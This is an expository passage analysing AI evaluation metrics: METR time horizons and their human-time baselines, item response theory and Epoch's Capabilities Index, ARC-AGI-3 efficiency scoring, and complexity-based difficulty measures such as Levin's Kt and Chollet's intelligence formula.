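Here α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5, a model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that β is about 0.56 and α about 4.0. The same curve gives a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

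The choice of threshold affects comparisons too. At 50% success, GPT-5's horizon was 49% longer than that of an earlier model, o3, but at 80% it was only 25% longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length.

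The threshold can instead be set at human reliability, so that the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds as often as people do. This horizon can become extremely long when the model's slope is close to the human one. Suppose a model has α = 6 and β = 1, while people have α = 4 and β = 0.8. The model is more reliable on short tasks but declines faster, and the two curves cross at 2^10 minutes, or about 17 hours. If a new model has the same α but a β of 0.85, the curves cross at 2^40 minutes, or about two million years, although the ordinary 50% horizon only rises from 64 minutes to 133. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* describes a case like this.

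### Whose time counts

METR's human testers are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They know little about the project when they start, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster, so using their times would reduce both the task's measured length and the model's horizon.

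A task's recorded length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had too few usable attempts for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released the suite, only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times.

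ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5, that gives a range from about one hour to five and a quarter hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

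If every human time is too low by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the factor cancels when we compare two models. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, but we can't check this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian also found a problem with the units. Across 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on a logarithmic plot.

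Human time is also a worse guide to difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success in video understanding, and similar results for a wide range of paid work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. METR also found that, even within software, models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

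By May 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a new version that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on the older plot had doubled every four months, and that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. A task that no model completes usefully gives little information about a horizon, however long the task takes a person.

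### Difficulty from patterns of success

If human time is an imperfect guide to what AI finds hard, an alternative is to estimate difficulty from the successes and failures of the AI systems themselves. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, does this. In its simplest version, the *Rasch model*, each system has an ability θ, each question (or "item") has a difficulty b, and

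$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A system with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, and a 50% chance for a question of difficulty 2. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of results. The same number of successes gives a system a higher estimated ability if its questions were harder.

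The predictions depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change them. Multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 doesn't change them either, if we also divide the gap by 10 in the formula. The data therefore can't determine the zero point or the unit, so we have to choose both, as we do with utilities.

Epoch AI, a research group, uses a similar statistical model for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. To fix the scale, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. A model that scores 170 is then as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch had chosen 0 and 1 instead, that model would score 2. Because the ratio between scores depends on this choice,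 it would be wrong to call the model 13% more capable than GPT-5, or twice as capable.

Changing the index's zero or unit doesn't affect comparisons of speed, but these comparisons need another assumption. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on Epoch's index since October 2025 as before. Suppose a company's best score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next, so progress doubles. If we replace each score x with 2^(x/10), the gains become 8,192 and 49,152, and progress is six times as fast in the second year. The new scores rank models in the same order and predict the same results if we change the curve to match. "Twice as fast" therefore depends on the convention that the curve is logistic. That convention is reasonable, but we can't establish from the results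 that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of capability.

Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure such as human time, but that this makes its scores harder to interpret. Converting the scores back into human time can be unreliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation and part from the internal research being messier than the benchmark tasks.

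On METR's own tasks, the two approaches agree surprisingly well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability with item response theory, and once rescaled to fit, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). They matched the published horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizon estimates did. METR's plot may therefore be a better measure of ability than of time.

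### Difficult for which systems?

If the Rasch model were exactly right, the difference in difficulty between two questions would be the same for any group of test-takers. Real groups differ in which questions are hard for them, as people and models did on the logic and counting questions in Humanity's First Exam. Suppose 90% of people answer a counting question correctly and 60% answer a logic question correctly, and these rates are reversed for models. If everyone within a group has the same ability, the logic question is 1.8 units harder than the counting question for people and 1.8 units easier for models. If we pool equal numbers of people and models, both questions have a success rate of 75% and appear equally difficult.

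In the basic model, a question that every system gets right has no finite difficulty estimate, because lowering the estimate always improves the fit. Likewise, if every system gets a question wrong, raising the estimate always improves the fit. A single new correct answer can change that question's estimated difficulty from infinite to finite, although the question itself hasn't changed.

Splitting is a problem here too. If a test includes 16 slightly different versions of one task, a system that is good at that task gets credit 16 times. METR gives such a family the weight of four separate tasks, the square root of 16. This is a compromise between counting every version fully and counting the family as one task, but there is no obvious reason to prefer the square root to some other compromise. Nguyen and Fithian's model instead estimates how similar the tasks in a family are.

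In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to measure difficulty independently of the systems tested. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and had a language model, GPT-4o, use them to rate questions from 0 upward. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if a model answers 80% of level-2 questions and 20% of level-4 questions correctly, a logistic curve fitted to those results crosses 50% at level 3, so its ability on that scale is 3.

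These ratings don't change when a new model is added to the comparison, which is an advantage over the Rasch model. The method also gives a profile of strengths instead of a single number. But the ratings depend on the wording of the guides and on the rater. If a different language model rated every question one level higher on a scale, each system's measured ability on that scale would also rise by one level.

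### Actions compared with people's

Neither human time nor success rate measures how efficiently a system solved the task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple video games without instructions, scores efficiency directly. A player has to find out how each game works, what the goal is and how to reach it, so wasted actions are a sign of slow learning.

Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if a person needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

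$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that finishes four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

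ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, has a slightly different equation from the published scoring page. It applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, so a level can be worth up to 1.32. Suppose an AI plays the first four of five levels far more efficiently than people and takes twice the human number of actions on the last. It scores 85% under the scoring page's equation and 96.5% under the paper's.

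Squaring is also a choice, which the paper defends as a way to separate near-human play from clumsy play. Squaring can reverse a ranking. Suppose two levels have equal weight, and system A is as efficient as people on one and a tenth as efficient on the other, while system B is 60% as efficient as people on both. B leads by 60% to 55% without squaring, but A leads by 50.5% to 36% with it.

The human baseline for each level is the median player among those who completed it, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. In one of the public games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten people reached the end. In another, only 2 of 12 did, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two.

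ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. If five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, switching to the current baseline raises it from 10 to 14 actions, and the score of an AI that takes 20 actions rises from 25% to 49%. This switch and an increase in the cap from 100% to 115% together raised overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes between turns, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. At the lowest reasoning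 setting above none, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so it appears to use the setup that preserves hidden reasoning.

In that setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The score counts only moves that affect the game, not the reasoning between them. The model's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience a player needs, and leaving out computation fits that aim. Ranking the players by cost would give a different order.

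The designers still used rarity to screen the games. They accepted a level only if random play would complete it no more than once in 10,000 attempts (13.3 bits), though they were more lenient with opening levels. In one game, the chance that random play completes the first level is exactly 1 in 355 (8.5 bits). The screening excludes levels that a player can pass by luck, but scores on the remaining levels depend on actions rather than bits.

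### Difficulty as the cost of finding a solution

All of these measures need people or AI systems to set the scale. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher in AI evaluation, proposed a definition of difficulty that needs neither. It looks for the cheapest policy that performs well enough, counting both the length of its program and the time it takes to run:

$$\text{difficulty} = \min_{\pi \text{ good enough}} \left[\ell(\pi) + \log_2 t(\pi)\right]$$

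Here ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is its number of steps. The formula is a version of *Levin's Kt complexity*, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

Levin described a search that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^-ℓ of the computing time. If that program needs t steps, it finishes after about 2^ℓ × t steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log2 t. Difficulty in this sense therefore measures the effort of a solver that starts with no idea where to look, but searches among programs instead of answers.

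This definition correctly makes Toby Ord's constant string far easier than a song that needs an 80,000-bit program. Printing ten million zeros takes at least ten million steps, which adds only about 23 bits to the program's 128, so the string's difficulty is at most about 151 bits.

Someone still has to decide what level of performance counts as good enough. A chess program that beats beginners may be much shorter than one that beats grandmasters, so "play chess" has no single difficulty. The result also depends on the reference machine, just as it does when program length is used alone.

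In *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter apply the same formula to continuous problems, such as finding the highest point of a curve. They first choose a precision ε, since a program can't search infinitely many points. They also require a proof that the answer is correct. Without this requirement, the difficulty of a problem whose answer is 1 would never exceed the length of the program `print 1`.

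Their example is to maximize 3x² + x for x between −1 and 1, with a precision of 0.001. Checking all 2,000 intervals of that width gives an upper limit on the difficulty of about 11 bits plus a constant. With a precision of one in a million, the limit rises to 21 bits plus the constant. But a short proof works at any precision. The curve is flat only at x = −1/6, so the maximum is there or at one of the ends. The value is 2 at x = −1, −1/12 at x = −1/6 and 4 at x = 1, so the maximum is at x = 1. Using smaller intervals raises the score of the best one without limit but hardly affects the difficulty of a problem that calculus can solve.

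Alpcan and colleagues also justify adding length to the logarithm of time. For a typical problem with N candidates and no useful structure, a program can either store the location of the answer, which adds about log2 N bits to its length, or test every candidate, which adds about log2 N to the time term. The total is about the same either way. But their formula doesn't include the number of machines, so a million machines searching for one second count the same as one machine searching for one second.

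The main obstacle is calculating the minimum. Any program that solves the task gives an upper limit, but a better one may exist. To rule that out, we would have to run through the programs that would give a lower value, and every extra bit of difficulty doubles the work. At a billion steps per second, this would take about 37 years for a difficulty of 60 bits and 38 million years for 80 bits. Alpcan and colleagues also prove a lower limit, but it excludes very little because it grows only with the logarithm of the length of the problem's description. If checking a proof takes one step per bit, a problem that takes 1,024 bits to state has a difficulty of at least 10 bits.

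### Chollet's adjustment for what a system already knew

A system can find a task easy because it learns well or because it has seen the answer. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, tried to separate these in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC-AGI-3 paper summarizes the idea as treating intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is

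$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the shortest adequate solution that is missing from the shortest solution to the training examples. *Priors* are the share of the solution the system started with, and *experience* is the relevant information it received during training, measured on the same scale. The full measure averages this over courses of training and tasks, and weights it by the level of skill and the value of each task.

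Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a task has 1,000 bits, and getting to it from the best solution to the training examples takes 600 more bits. Generalization difficulty is then 600/1,000, or 0.6. A system that started with 200 relevant bits and received 400 from training scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4), or 1. A system that started with none and needed 300 bits from training scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the training examples already contain everything the task requires, generalization difficulty is zero and so is every system's score.

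Each term is a ratio of program lengths, so it stays the same in a language that makes every program twice as long, but adding a fixed number of bits changes it. If the full solution is 100 bits longer on another machine but the missing part is the same length, generalization difficulty falls from 600/1,000 to 600/1,100, or about 0.55.

These lengths are even harder to find than Levin's. When running time isn't counted, no program can calculate the length of the shortest solution in general, because some short programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Measuring priors would also require finding the shortest solution that can use the AI system itself as a resource. For a large language model, that means searching for every useful way to exploit billions of parameters.

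The ARC benchmarks therefore try to hold priors and experience fixed instead of calculating the formula. They use new puzzles that require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. It is difficult to guarantee that both stay fixed. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's color code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although nothing in the prompt mentioned it. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data, so it had more experience than the test allowed for.

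### Enlarging, splitting and re-encoding again

On Tim Tyler's question about the smallest prime above a million, every measure of difficulty improves on counting outcomes, because none of them depends on the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from a billion to a trillion adds about 10 bits to the score of the right answer. It doesn't change how long a person takes to find the answer by counting up from a million, how many AI systems succeed, or how many candidates they try. The shortest program doesn't need to include the ceiling either.

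The other changes cause more trouble:

| Measure | What splitting can change | What re-encoding can change | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-normalized score | Random play, if a button has several copies | The spacing of scores, if points follow a new rule | The human player |
| Time horizon | The length of tasks, if testers divide or join them | Human times | The people timed |
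| Item response theory | The weight of a skill, if questions have near-copies | Success rates | The systems tested |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | The number of actions | How quickly people understand the game | The human players |
| Kt and Chollet's measure | Little, if a short program covers every part | Program lengths, by up to a constant | The reference machine |

Suppose a person completes an ARC-AGI-3 level with 5 clicks and 5 moves, and an AI uses 5 clicks and 15 moves. The AI scores (10/20)², or 25%. If each click counted as two actions, one to select and one to confirm, the AI would score (15/25)², or 36%, for the same play.

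Joining tasks has a similar effect on time horizons. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete only 43% of eight-hour tasks that require it to get eight such tasks right in a row. METR avoids this by excluding tasks that split easily into independent parts. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Re-encoding a task matters when difficulty is measured by how long people take. Most people take much longer to multiply two four-digit numbers when they are written in Roman numerals. A program can convert the numerals with a few extra lines, so Kt barely changes, but the human time could rise tenfold and raise a model's measured horizon. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone deciding whether to give the work to a model wants to know how long a person would take to do it in the form in which it arrives.

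It is also easier to investigate how much a difficulty measure depends on a population than how much it depends on a machine. METR can time more people, and ARC Prize can recruit new players and see how much the baselines change. Nobody can calculate the Kt of a realistic programming task on one reference machine, let alone compare it across several.
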